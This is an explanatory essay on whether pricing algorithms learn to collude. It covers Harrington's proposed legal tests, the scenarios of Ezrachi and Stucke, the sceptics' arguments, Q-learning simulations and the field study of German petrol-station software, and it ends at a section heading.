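# Joseph Harrington and the debate over whether pricing algorithms will learn to collude

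## Algorithmic collusion and two views that take it seriously

Algorithmic collusion is collusion between firms through pricing software. The term covers traditional cartels whose members use programs to carry out an agreement. It also covers a possibility that economists and competition lawyers began to discuss in the mid-2010s. Firms might independently adopt programs that learn by trial and error how to earn more, and those programs might end up keeping prices high together without any agreement between the firms. Joseph Harrington, an economist at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the law should prepare for this autonomous kind of collusion without waiting to find out how common it is. Two law professors, Ariel Ezrachi of Oxford and Maurice Stucke of the University of Tennessee, rate the danger higher than Harrington does.

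Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, starts from two online sellers of the same goods, booksellers for instance. Shoppers can compare prices in seconds, so margins are thin. The manager at one firm hands pricing over to a learning program. She doesn't understand how it works and couldn't predict what pricing rule it will settle on; she has only the developer's word that it makes money. Unknown to her, the manager at the other firm has just done the same, in the same state of ignorance. For a while profits dip slightly as the programs experiment. Then prices start to climb, profits climb with them, and both come to rest above where they began. Each manager calls the trial a success and keeps the software. (The paper belongs to its journal's 2018 volume, and other writers usually cite it by that year.)

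### What counts as collusion

The competitive price is the price firms charge when each does the best it can for itself, without coordination. It can exceed cost, since a firm may have some power over price on its own. Harrington counts any price above the competitive one as supracompetitive, whatever the cause. Firms could lobby a government for a price floor, for example, and customers would then pay supracompetitive prices although nobody had colluded. Pricing software can also lead to such prices without collusion. Deng (2025), in *As AI Regulations and Price-Fixing Allegations Pick Up*, an overview for the consultancy BRG, describes one theoretical model in which sellers' pricing experiments lead them to underestimate how strongly customers react to a high price, so they mistakenly set prices too high. In another, prices rise simply because the firms' programs update at different speeds.

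Harrington defines collusion as firms' common use of a reward-punishment scheme to sustain supracompetitive prices, whether or not doing so is illegal. A reward-punishment scheme is a pricing rule that answers a rival's high price with high prices later and a rival's low price with low prices later. Collusion is tacit when firms reach it without communicating. According to Deng, most recent studies of pricing algorithms have adopted this definition of collusion.

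Harrington illustrates it with two firms and two prices. Each cell below gives firm I's profit for one period, then firm II's.

| | Firm II prices low | Firm II prices high |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm I prices low** | 2, 2 | 6, 1 |
| **Firm I prices high** | 1, 6 | 4, 4 |

If the firms meet only once, each earns more by pricing low, whatever the other does. It earns 2 instead of 1 if its rival prices low, and 6 instead of 4 if its rival prices high. So both price low and earn 2, although each would earn 4 if both priced high. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the low price is the competitive price.

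Repetition changes the sums. Let d be the weight a firm puts on next period's profit compared with this period's, so that a unit of profit two periods away counts as d², and so on. Suppose both firms' programs follow the same rule: price high as long as both have priced high so far, and after any low price, price low for good. A program that keeps to the high price earns 4 in every period, which is worth 4/(1−d) in total. A program that undercuts earns 6 once and 2 for ever after. The high price therefore holds if

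$$\frac{4}{1-d} \;\geq\; 6 + \frac{2d}{1-d},$$

which simplifies to d ≥ 1/2. At d = 0.9 the comparison is 40 against 24, and undercutting is a bad idea. At d = 0.3 it is roughly 5.7 against 6.9, and the high price falls apart. The threat is also credible, because once both firms price low, a firm that went back to the high price alone would earn 1 instead of 2. And the punishment has to last. A single period of low prices would cost the undercutter 2, exactly what it had gained by undercutting, and later.

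When the scheme works, an observer can't detect it from prices alone. Both firms charge the high price every period and neither has to punish the other, so their prices look the same as those of two firms charging a government-set minimum price. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to find out how each firm would have responded if the other had cut its price.

### Three answers about what programs can do

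The kind of learning program Harrington has in mind contains a pricing rule, which assigns a price to every situation the program can distinguish, and a learning method, which revises that rule based on the profits it brings. In the two-price example, a situation is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are four possible situations. The permanent-punishment rule sets a high price if both previous prices were high and a low price otherwise.

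Programs can carry out collusion, since someone could write a collusive pricing rule into them. Harrington says they can also learn such a rule by themselves in a simple setting, relying on simulations by the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues in which two learning programs colluded more often than they competed. When he considers whether programs can learn it in an actual market, he says, "We do not know, and I am skeptical of anyone who thinks they know."

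The paper gives some reason for the caution. Against a rival whose pricing rule stays fixed, certain learning methods are sure to find the best reply eventually. When the rival is learning too, the best reply keeps changing. Learning may never settle, and if it does, theory does not predict a single outcome. The programs could end up at the competitive price or at a reward-punishment scheme. The simulations had two sellers, two prices and a market in which nothing else changed, and Harrington leaves open how far their result would hold in a more complex market.

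### The legal gap and the proposed ban

Harrington sees the uncertainty over whether pricing algorithms will learn to collude as a reason to prepare a legal response rather than wait, because on his account American law currently has none.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 US statute against restraints of trade, forbids firms to agree to limit competition. To prove an agreement, plaintiffs almost always need evidence that the firms communicated. High prices by themselves are lawful. More surprisingly, collusion in Harrington's sense is also lawful, because courts punish the communication that leads to collusion rather than the collusion itself.

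They do so because a manager's strategy is hidden. Suppose one petrol station raises its price and the station across the road follows. The wholesale price may have gone up for both. Or the first station may have been inviting the other to collude, and the other may have accepted because it expected the first to return to the old price otherwise. The posted prices are the same in both cases. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, added in 1988 that even a court that disliked such pricing would struggle to find a remedy, because it could hardly order a firm to set prices without regard to how competitors will react.

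In the booksellers' case, the managers did not communicate, and they had no shared plan because neither foresaw what the software would do. Harrington considers whether the programs themselves could have reached the "meeting of minds" that courts look for. He discusses the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's argument that a machine can manipulate symbols correctly without understanding them, and the objections to it. He concludes that even someone with a good argument that software can understand would be unlikely to persuade a court that two programs had agreed on anything. The US Department of Justice took a similar view in 2017, when it wrote that firms that independently adopt the same or similar pricing algorithms are unlikely to face antitrust liability.

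Fisher (2025), in a magazine article on AI pricing, finds no consensus yet on whether existing antitrust law can deal with autonomous algorithmic collusion. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (2026), a law review article, argues that it can, because the assumptions that led courts to tolerate tacit collusion between people do not apply to software. Harrington would accept much of that reasoning, but he doubts that judges can act on it under the Sherman Act as it stands. His doubt seems more likely to be right for now, because there is no communication or meeting of minds to point to.

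Harrington argues that investigators can examine a program's pricing rule in a way they could not examine a strategy in someone's head. The law could therefore prohibit the collusive rule itself instead of relying on the communication that used to lead to it. He proposes banning certain pricing rules outright. In the two-price example, the ban would cover any rule that makes a firm's price depend on its rival's past prices. Firms could still charge high or low prices, but they could not use them to reward or punish a rival. Harrington adds that this ban would be far too crude for a real market, where firms have honest reasons to watch each other's prices. As a legal basis, he suggests Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and does not require an agreement.

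An investigator could try to find the pricing rule by reading the program's code. That may work for Q-learning, the trial-and-error method in Calvano's simulations, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run profit from each price in each situation. The rule is to charge the price with the highest estimate. Reading a neural network's code doesn't reveal its rule, so Harrington expects investigators to rely mostly on feeding in data and observing the prices that come out. They could hold cost and demand fixed, vary only the rivals' prices, see whether the program responds to a price cut with a punishment, and repeat this over a representative sample of market conditions. But the program keeps learning, so the rule an investigator tests in June may differ from the one that produced the suspicious prices in January.

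Any such ban will make mistakes. If it covers too few rules, it misses collusion (false negatives). If it covers too many, it catches firms that are competing (false positives), and customers lose whatever those firms' software was doing well. Harrington proposes to judge a candidate ban by a ratio:

$$LR = \frac{\Pr(\text{the ban catches a rule, if the rule is collusive})}{\Pr(\text{the ban catches a rule, if the rule is competitive})}$$

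A ban that caught 80 per cent of collusive rules and 10 per cent of competitive ones would score 8. The aim is a reasonably high score, not the highest possible, because a very narrow ban could score well by almost never catching an innocent firm while most collusion continued. According to the paper, the approach fails if every property that makes a rule useful for collusion also makes it efficient, because every possible ban would then score low. Regulators could then choose only between a ban that does little to stop collusion and one that discourages competition.

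Harrington's first guess is that the properties do differ. Efficient software estimates demand, finds the best price for current conditions, adjusts quickly when conditions change, and tailors prices to customers. None of this requires influencing what rivals charge next, and tailored prices hinder collusion because rivals cannot easily see them. Harrington defends the guess for demand estimation and tailored prices but says little about quick adjustment, where it seems weakest. A program that matches a rival's price cut within minutes is competing hard, but it is also punishing the rival for the cut. Harrington says the guess needs testing and proposes simulating markets in which learning programs sometimes collude and sometimes compete, looking for properties that appear only in the collusive cases, then rerunning the simulations with those properties forbidden to see whether prices fall.

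A newer result raises a problem that the ratio does not capture. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes a proof by Natalie Collina, Eshwar Arunachaleswaran, Aaron Roth and two colleagues that prices can stay high even if neither seller threatens the other. One seller in their model uses a learning method that guarantees it no regret, meaning that in hindsight it could not have earned more by swapping every use of one price for some other price. Its rival ignores it and picks prices at random, with fixed odds that heavily favor very high ones. The learner's prices rise, the random seller occasionally undercuts them, both earn high, nearly equal profits, and neither would gain by switching to a different program. This is not collusion on Harrington's definition, but customers still pay supracompetitive prices, and a ban on reward-punishment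 schemes would not cover the random seller because it does not react to its rival.

Jason Hartline, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, would go further and allow only no-regret methods, since prices end up competitive when every seller uses one. His group has devised a way to check for regret without seeing any code. Its follow-up paper, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), responds to the proof by noting that the random seller does have regret, so an audit of both sellers would catch it. But this rule would outlaw software for setting prices badly. "One way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb," Roth told Quanta Magazine, and antitrust law has not so far treated that as an offence.

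### Ezrachi and Stucke's four scenarios

Ezrachi and Stucke, both competition lawyers, classify algorithmic collusion by what the humans did. Their four scenarios, developed in articles and in the 2016 book *Virtual Competition*, range from plain conspiracy to a case where there may be nobody to blame.

In the *messenger* scenario, people agree to fix prices and use computers to carry out the agreement and detect cheating. The software is a tool, so ordinary cartel law applies. In the *hub and spoke* scenario, competitors use the same outside company's pricing algorithm, the hub, which may align their prices even if they never speak to each other. Whether that is illegal depends largely on what the firms knew and intended when they signed up.

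In the *predictable agent* scenario, the firms make no agreement. Each designs its own program to respond to the market in a way that rivals can anticipate, for instance by matching any price cut at once, and each knows that the others are likely to do the same. The firms have made tacit collusion easier, and may well have meant to, but each acted alone. In the *digital eye* scenario, firms give programs that can watch much of the market at once a goal such as profit, and the programs work out for themselves how to reach it. If they arrive at tacit collusion, no human intended or designed it, and possibly no human knows about it. Harrington's booksellers belong in this last scenario.

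Ezrachi and Stucke argue from market conditions. Lawyers have long held that tacit collusion is most likely where a few firms sell similar products, can see each other's prices, can retaliate quickly, and face little threat from new entrants or powerful buyers. Pricing software strengthens several of these conditions. It tracks rivals' prices continuously and responds to a cut before many customers have noticed it, so the firm that cuts gains little. It also avoids the panic and grudges that can end an understanding between human managers. Ezrachi and Stucke conclude that algorithms could bring about tacit collusion in markets that were already close to it, where human managers had been just too slow or too poorly informed to sustain it. They do not expect this where products differ a great deal, sellers are many or prices are hard to observe, because faster software does not create the missing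 conditions.

The two-price example supports part of this argument. If programs change prices every few minutes, the next period is only minutes away, so d is very close to 1 and easily satisfies the condition d ≥ 1/2. But the condition only determines when firms will *keep* a high price they already have. It doesn't explain how two programs that start out competing would reach one, which Harrington says nobody understands. Ezrachi and Stucke are more willing than he is to conclude that, because some markets suit collusion, software will probably bring it about in some of them. Harrington wants to see it happen first, at least in a simulation closer to a real market.

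They also want different things from regulators. Harrington would test the pricing rule, while Ezrachi and Stucke focus more on market conditions and recommend action on market transparency and technical limits on the data that algorithms may use. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) gives their approach some support because, when simulated sellers change prices at different moments, as real ones do, collusive outcomes depend heavily on the information the programs use to set prices. The two camps are close on other points. Ezrachi and Stucke proposed a "collusion incubator", much like Harrington's simulated markets, and independently had the idea of using Section 5.

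### Harrington since 2018

Harrington has since written with people on both sides of the argument about simulations. In 2020, Harrington, Calvano and the three other economists behind the simulations published "Protecting Consumers from Collusive Prices Due to AI" in *Science*. In August 2024, Harrington, Ibrahim Abada, Xavier Lambin and Janusz Meylahn released a review, "Algorithmic collusion: Where are we and where should we be going?" Abada and Lambin had coined the phrase "seeming collusion" for simulated high prices that may come from programs learning badly.

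Harrington's other recent work is mostly about pricing software that an outside company supplies to several competitors, an arrangement Ezrachi and Stucke call hub and spoke. His conclusions about this software are firmer. Harrington (2024) wrote that a study of German petrol stations "found evidence of anticompetitive effect". By January 2026 his wording was stronger, and *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel* (Harrington, 2026) says the same study has shown that a third party's algorithm caused higher petrol prices. The article lists three ways such a supplier can do harm: it can run a price-fixing agreement for its clients, pass information between them, or push prices up by itself without their knowledge.

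Harrington now accepts that pricing software has raised prices in at least one actual market, a claim that is not in the 2018 paper. But the 2026 article treats the petrol result as a case of shared software, and every route to harm it lists involves a common supplier. The booksellers did not need a common supplier. Harrington's published remarks on programs like theirs still describe laboratory work, which continues the research plan of the 2018 paper. "What we're trying to do is create collusion in the lab," Harrington told Quanta Magazine in October 2025, with the aim of then learning how to destroy it.

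## The sceptics' case and what simulations say about it

Harrington's two-price example shows when two sellers will keep a high price they already share. Economists who doubt that pricing programs will often collude accept that arithmetic, but they think the hard part comes earlier, when firms must settle, without talking, on a high price and on what happens to anyone who undercuts it. Kai-Uwe Kühn, an economist at the University of East Anglia and former chief economist of the European Commission's competition department, argued this on a panel with Harrington and Stucke in November 2018. The transcript is the FTC's *Competition and Consumer Protection in the 21st Century* (2018).

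### Why coordination is hard

Kühn separates the problem of stability from that of coordination. A high price is stable if no firm would gain by undercutting it. To coordinate, firms must reach a common understanding of what each should do and what happens if one of them doesn't. Economic theory deals almost entirely with stability, because coordination is very hard to model. It can therefore identify the high prices that firms could sustain, but it can't show how likely they are to reach them. Kühn grants that rapid price changes may help stability, but whether they help coordination is a separate question.

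Kühn's evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which people play the part of firms. When there are two players with two options each, people experiment and often end up cooperating. With three players who can't talk, "it just all collapses". Even pairs fail to cooperate in more complex games, for example when firms have limited capacity or more strategies to choose from. In one of his own projects, on mergers, the subjects would not collude tacitly, but as soon as they could communicate they behaved just as the theory predicted. They had to discuss conditional plans, because announcing prices was not enough. One player threatened to punish a low price, the other asked why anyone would do that, and they kept talking until both understood the reason.

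Kühn argues that rationality can't solve this problem, even for software that pursues profit without distraction. In an equilibrium, no firm can gain by changing its strategy alone, and a pricing game usually has several equilibria. In Harrington's example with d = 0.9, it is an equilibrium for both programs to price high and punish any low price permanently, but also for both to price low forever. Even if a perfectly rational firm knows that its rival is perfectly rational, it doesn't know which of the two equilibria the rival is playing.

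Kühn adds that the high price is riskier, because a firm that raises its price alone loses money. The example allows a rough check. At d = 0.9, a firm that starts high earns 40 in total if its rival also starts high, and 19 if the rival always prices low. A firm that always prices low earns 24 and 20 in those cases. Starting high therefore earns 16 more if the rival also starts high and 1 less if it doesn't, so it pays when the chance of the rival starting high is better than one in seventeen. At d = 0.55 the high price is still stable, but that chance must be above about 69 per cent.

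So the risk argument is strongest where prices change slowly. If a program can return to the low price within minutes, a failed attempt to lead prices upwards costs very little, as Ezrachi and Stucke also point out. But the check allows each firm only two strategies and one rival. Real firms can choose between many high prices and punishments, and every additional rival also has to go along with the higher price.

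Other sceptics reach similar conclusions. Kühn and Steven Tadelis, an economist at Berkeley, wrote in a 2017 presentation that "coordination problems are hard to solve without communication, even in simple static games". Schwalbe's *Algorithms, Machine Learning, and Collusion* (2018) reviewed the laboratory work and computer scientists' research on cooperation between programs. He found that legal scholars had assumed algorithmic collusion to be far easier than either body of research suggests, and called it "not a particularly relevant competitive concern at present". But he noted that programs were starting to learn to communicate in limited ways. At the FTC hearing, the consultant Ai Deng said that a program able to collude reliably would most likely have to be deliberately designed to do so.

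If that is right, existing law has more evidence and conduct to act on than Harrington thinks. Engineers who build in a collusive mechanism leave documents and potential witnesses. Rivals who show each other their algorithms are in effect exchanging future prices, which Kühn would treat as illegal. He also doubted that Harrington's tests could recognise a collusive rule, since matching a rival's price cut is normal in markets where sellers take turns setting prices, and those markets tend to be very competitive. Harrington sympathised with the difficulty but held that collusion is a distinct kind of conduct, not just slightly weaker competition.

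### Ezrachi and Stucke's reply

Ezrachi and Stucke (2020), in *Sustainable and Unchallenged Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, base part of their answer on the law. Courts in America and Europe accept that a few rivals who watch each other closely can keep prices high without communicating, so they refuse to infer an agreement from parallel prices. If tacit collusion among three or more firms were practically impossible, high parallel prices would prove that the firms had secretly communicated, and courts could convict on that evidence, but none do. This argument mostly shows what judges assume. They may require proof of communication simply to avoid convicting firms that never communicated, whatever usually happens in such markets.

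Their objection to the experiments is better. Laboratory subjects interact for a few hours, whereas firms face the same rivals for years and learn how they react. Ezrachi and Stucke call this "industry awareness" and suggest that it can help firms coordinate, as talking does in the laboratory. They cite a study of Chile, where petrol stations had to post their prices on a government website from 2012 and margins rose by 10 per cent on average. The rise is consistent with firms learning to follow one another once they could see each other's prices, but some of them may also have talked.

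They also cite an experiment by Nan Zhou and colleagues, who wrote a program to push a human opponent towards collusion. The two played 600 rounds, each choosing how much to produce, and reached almost full collusion in about 400, compared with about 800 for two people. Because the researchers designed the program to do this, the result supports the predictable agent scenario, in which firms choose software that rivals can read, more than the fear that programs will discover collusion by themselves.

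The relevant evidence for the fear that pricing algorithms will learn to collude is on Q-learning. Ezrachi and Stucke report experiments in which two Q-learning programs, with up to 100 prices to choose from, reached tacit collusion in more than 60 per cent of cases.

### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning program stores its profit estimates in a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price. The table in Harrington's example has eight entries. Each estimate assumes that the program will choose the price with the highest estimated profit from then on.

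1. The program finds the row for the current situation.
2. Usually it charges the price with the highest estimate in that row. Now and then it picks a price at random, which is called exploration, and it does so less and less as time passes.
3. It records the profit and the new situation.
4. It revises the single entry it has just used.

The revision follows this rule:

$$Q(s,p) \;\leftarrow\; (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + d\,\max_{p'}Q(s',p')\right]$$

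Here s is the situation, p the price charged, π the profit earned, s′ the new situation, and d the weight on next period's profit. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one new result moves the old estimate.

Suppose both sellers priced high last period, and the program's estimate for pricing low now is 30. It tries the low price and earns 6. Its rival will respond with low prices from now on, and the highest estimate in the new row is 20. With d = 0.9, the term in brackets is 6 + 0.9 × 20 = 24. If α is 0.1, the estimate for pricing low falls from 30 to 29.4, and each further attempt moves it a tenth of the remaining distance towards 24. If the estimate for pricing high is near 40, the program will undercut only when it explores.

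Nothing in the table represents a rival, an agreement or a threat. This considerably weakens Kühn's point about rationality, because the program never reasons about which equilibrium to play and reaches one, if at all, by trial and error.

Undercutting looks unprofitable to a pricing program only if its rival already punishes it. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that when the rival is still picking prices at random, the best reply can't be collusive, because the rival isn't punishing undercutting. Collusion has to emerge later, as both programs explore less, which is one reason it takes so long.

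### The simulations by Calvano and colleagues

Harrington describes an early version with two prices, in which Calvano and colleagues ran the market 1,000 times, for a million periods each. The programs ended up competing in 18.3 per cent of the runs and using some collusive strategy in more than half. Learning a collusive strategy took 165,000 periods on average, which is about 115 days if prices change once a minute and nearly 19 years if they change hourly.

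Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published the full study in 2020. Two sellers offered similar but not identical products, so the cheaper one attracted more customers but not all of them. Each program chose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the joint-monopoly price, and remembered only the last period's prices. With 225 possible pairs of last-period prices and 15 choices for each pair, each program's table had 3,375 entries.

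The authors measured the outcome by the profit gain:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi}-\pi_C}{\pi_M-\pi_C}$$

Here π̄ is the sellers' average profit once learning has settled, π_C is the competitive profit, and π_M is the profit each would earn if the two maximised their joint profit. A gain of 0 means profits are at the competitive level, and a gain of 1 means they are at the monopoly level. In Harrington's example, where the competitive profit is 2 and the monopoly profit is 4, sellers who averaged 3.7 would have a profit gain of 0.85. Calvano and colleagues found average gains of roughly 0.7 to 0.9, depending on how fast the programs learned and how much they explored.

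High profits don't establish collusion in Harrington's sense, so the authors also tested for punishment. After the programs had settled, they forced one to cut its price for a single period. The other responded by cutting its own price, and over the next several periods both prices rose to about their earlier levels. This punishment is milder than the one in Harrington's example, which is permanent.

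They also added sellers, which bears on Kühn's laboratory evidence. The average profit gain fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Prices fell, but they did not collapse as Kühn describes among human players. However, all the sellers used the same learning method with the same settings, and few real markets would be like that. The tables also grow very quickly as sellers are added. With four sellers and 15 prices each, every program needs about 759,000 entries, and Kühn had warned at the hearing that the number of dimensions is a curse in problems like this.

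### Learning time and choice of method

The most practical objection is that the programs learn too slowly. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* compares the million periods that the 2020 programs needed with the pace at German petrol stations, where prices change about once an hour. At that rate, learning would take 114 years. A firm could train its program in a simulated market first, but it would have to guess what its rivals' programs will be like. The paper also finds that more advanced methods can learn collusive pricing much faster in the same simplified market, with each program's rule a best reply to the other's, though this happened only in some runs. Slow learning is therefore a weak reason for long-term comfort, but it counts against the idea that plain Q-learning is already raising prices unaided.

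Few firms may be using plain Q-learning. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that the method is widespread in commercial pricing, although most of the simulation literature is built on it. Its review of that literature covers sellers who move in turn, a case in which Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, found that Q-learning programs also colluded. The review also includes a result that Q-learning programs do not collude if they explore enough. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, makes the broader criticism from computer science that simple simulated markets let researchers use simple algorithms and so avoid many of the problems that practitioners face.

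### Punishment or poor learning

Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin raised a different doubt, that high prices might be only "seeming collusion". They simulated programs trading a storable good, with electricity batteries as the application, and got high prices as well. They argued that such prices could come from too little exploration. A program that stops experimenting early may stay at a high price because it never properly learned what a lower one would earn.

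An experiment by John Asker and colleagues makes the sceptics' case hard to dismiss. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports that prices rose even though the Q-learning programs had no memory of past prices and so could not reward or punish a rival for them. Asker and colleagues traced the rise to how the programs learn. Each program updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged, which leaves its estimates for every other price out of date.

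The 2020 programs did have a memory, and they did react to a price cut. But Epivent and Lambin found that forcing a program to raise its price also set off a price war, and no sensible reward-punishment scheme punishes a rival for charging more. The reaction to a price cut may therefore be the programs working their way back to a familiar situation from one they have rarely met. This makes the reaction to a forced price cut weaker evidence that the programs learned a reward-punishment scheme. The finding matters less for incentives, because a seller that would face a price war after undercutting has a reason not to undercut, whatever caused the war.

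### High prices without threats

The proof by Collina, Arunachaleswaran, Roth and colleagues, in which a seller picks prices at random, goes further because its high prices do not depend on threats or on programs learning badly. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that Q-learning firms' prices can stay supracompetitive in a way that tests for punishment miss.

Harrington's definition leaves such prices out. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* instead defines collusion by its result, using "algorithmic collusion" for any supracompetitive prices that algorithms produce, while warning that the two ideas shouldn't be confused. A definition that wide also covers prices that are high by mistake. Hansen, Misra and Pai show that programs which ignore their rivals can end up charging as much as the joint-monopoly price because their price experiments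 happen to move together. It seems better to keep Harrington's narrow meaning of collusion and accept that a law against it would not prevent every harmful price.

Kühn assumes that firms need a common plan to keep prices high, but in the proof's setting they don't. His distinction between stability and coordination still applies, though to the choice of programs rather than prices. The proof shows that the pair of programs is stable once both firms have adopted them, but it doesn't explain why one firm would start out with a program that ignores its rival and mostly charges very high prices.

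### From matched programs to actual firms

For algorithms to collude, managers also have to choose the software and let it set prices without overriding it. In an October 2025 experiment, Hans-Theo Normann and colleagues had people set prices in a repeated market. Some could let an algorithm that had learned to collude on its own set their prices, while others received its recommendations and could override them. Prices in both groups were lower than among people who had no algorithm. An algorithm that colludes well with a copy of itself may therefore do little to raise prices when people decide whether and when to use it.

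Pricing programs have a similar problem with programs they have not trained against. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Nicolas Eschenbaum and colleagues trained programs until they colluded and then matched them with unfamiliar ones. Collusion broke down and prices returned to the competitive level. Collusion survived when the researchers restricted the strategies the programs could learn, and they concluded that regulators should watch for firms coordinating the design of their algorithms. Kühn had recommended much the same in 2018.

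The simulations refute the strongest sceptical claim, that sellers can't reach high prices without communicating, and they show that even three or four sellers can do so. But they leave the coordination problem largely unsolved for firms that choose their software separately, at different times and from different developers, in markets where costs and customers keep changing. Schwalbe's judgement that the danger was minor "at present" was reasonable for such firms in 2018, and no simulation described here overturns it. That judgement is less reassuring where competitors buy their pricing software from the same company, because the supplier can then do much of the coordinating for them.

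## German petrol stations and shared pricing software

Researchers can inspect the pricing programs in simulations, but the markets are invented. German petrol stations provide detailed prices from a real market, although outsiders can't inspect the software that sets them. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2024), by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu, used these stations for the first field study of what happens to competition when firms adopt pricing algorithms on a large scale.

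### How the study worked

Since August 2013, German stations have had to report every price change immediately to a government unit, which passes the data on to websites, phone apps and car navigation systems. The authorities were worried about tacit collusion and wanted to help drivers find the cheapest station. But the same data let each station's software track rivals' prices. In an earlier draft with the same title, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used prices for every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018. According to trade publications, advanced pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017, so the data cover the periods before and after.

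No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the authors looked for signs of it in the prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), summarising the version that the journal accepted, list four signs:

- how often a station changes its price in a day
- how fast it reacts when a competitor changes its price
- how strongly it responds to jumps in the price of crude oil
- how strongly it responds to changes in the local weather

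For each station and each sign of adoption, the researchers found the week in which the behaviour changed most sharply. Because a single change could have many causes, they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two signs changed within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this standard, and most of the changes fell in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the new software.

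The next problem was that stations chose whether to adopt, so a station with an unusually good manager might buy the software and also earn more for other reasons. To address this, the authors used an instrumental variable, which affects whether a station adopts but has no other connection with its margins. They chose the adoption decision of the brand's headquarters, since brands had helped their stations pay for earlier technology such as electronic payment. They couldn't observe that decision either, so they used the share of the brand's stations that appeared to have adopted. As a check, the 2021 draft used local broadband quality instead, because most of this software runs over the internet, and the estimates were similar but somewhat larger.

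The brand instrument works only if headquarters didn't change anything else that affected margins when it rolled out the software. A brand might also rethink its pricing at that time, and the estimated effect of the software would then include the effect of both changes.

### Where margins rose

A station's margin is the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price. Clark and Ershov report that adopting the software raised margins by roughly 15 per cent overall, with a much stronger effect at stations that had competitors nearby. In the 2021 draft, stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change in margins, and their highest prices fell. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, in which case margins were almost 40 per cent higher than in markets where no station had adopted it.

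This pattern is more informative than the average. If the software only predicted demand better or followed wholesale costs more closely, it should also have helped stations without competitors. Better forecasting also doesn't explain why a station would gain only once its rivals had the software too.

The size of the effect is less settled than the pattern. For two-station markets where both stations adopted the software, Assad and colleagues found that margins rose by 28 per cent in a 2020 draft and by 38 per cent, or 3.2 cents a litre, in the 2021 draft. MSI (2024), a marketing institute that hosted a talk by Ershov, gives 30 per cent for markets with two or three stations. The 28 per cent figure still appears, for example in the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025). All of these are large increases for a business with thin margins.

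### Why the delay might mean learning

In the 2021 draft, margins in two-station markets didn't start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted the software. The authors took the delay as a sign that the programs were learning to collude, since the Q-learning programs in the simulations also needed a long time. They also found changes in behaviour that fit this reading and came at about the same time as the higher margins. Once both stations had adopted, each became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. The authors suggest that the programs had learned that undercutting is unprofitable if the rival always follows.

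The year-long delay counts against simple explanations such as better forecasting, which should help soon after installation. It is weaker evidence that the programs discovered collusion by trial and error, because plain Q-learning would need far more than a year at the rate petrol prices change. Commercial software starts from historical data, so it may learn much faster. But the supplier could have adjusted its product during that year, or station managers could have taken a year to stop overruling it.

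In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), a laboratory experiment by Normann and colleagues, between 45 and 86 per cent of participants adopted the algorithm, depending on the treatment and the stage of the experiment. But people repeatedly overrode its prices or undercut them, which discouraged others from adopting it. Suppliers of petrol pricing software say that a large majority of their customers let it run without intervention, though they have an interest in saying so. If this is true, German stations were closer to the simulations than to this experiment.

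### What the prices cannot reveal

Which stations the study counts as adopters depends on the signs the authors chose. The 2021 draft used three signs and classed about 30 per cent of stations as adopters, while the accepted version used four and classed 20 per cent. One of the four is how fast a station reacts to competitors, so the finding that adopters follow price cuts quickly is partly a result of how the study defines an adopter. But the definition doesn't include margins, and it doesn't explain why stations began to follow price cuts faster but not price rises.

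Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu also never saw the programs' pricing rules. Clark and Ershov call the immediate response to price cuts "somewhat analogous" to a punishment strategy. That is a fair description, but a competitive station also matches price cuts. Shell had introduced a price-matching policy in Germany in 2015, before the software spread. Brown and MacKay, in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that fast-reacting software can raise prices without collusion, because it lets a firm commit in advance to reacting to its rivals. Assad, Calvano and colleagues (2021), a group that includes all four petrol researchers, concede that higher margins don't necessarily reveal the strategies behind them.

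Nobody outside the trade knows which stations used the same software supplier, and this is the most important gap in the evidence. Assad, Calvano and colleagues found advertisements showing that at least one company offered its software to several brands. If two neighbouring stations bought it, one company was setting or recommending both prices, and its program did not have to learn to coordinate with another supplier's program. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of petrol-pricing software to find out which stations share a supplier.

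Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, cites the study as evidence about shared, third-party pricing algorithms and names a2i Systems, whose petrol software German stations widely adopted. Harrington also writes that autonomous algorithmic collusion, in which independent programs learn to set supracompetitive prices, "has not yet been documented in actual markets", and so doesn't count the German result as an example of it. The caution seems right, but the data don't establish that a common supplier explains the result either.

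Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim also studied shared pricing software, in American flats, in a 2023 study that Harrington cites. They found that buildings with the software raised rents in booms and lowered them in busts more than other buildings in the same market, as efficient software should. They also found that where more buildings used the software, rents could be higher both in those buildings and in buildings without it. This agrees with the German result that the spread of the software matters, but it is no better evidence that separate programs learned to collude.

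### Harrington's test for coordinated adoption

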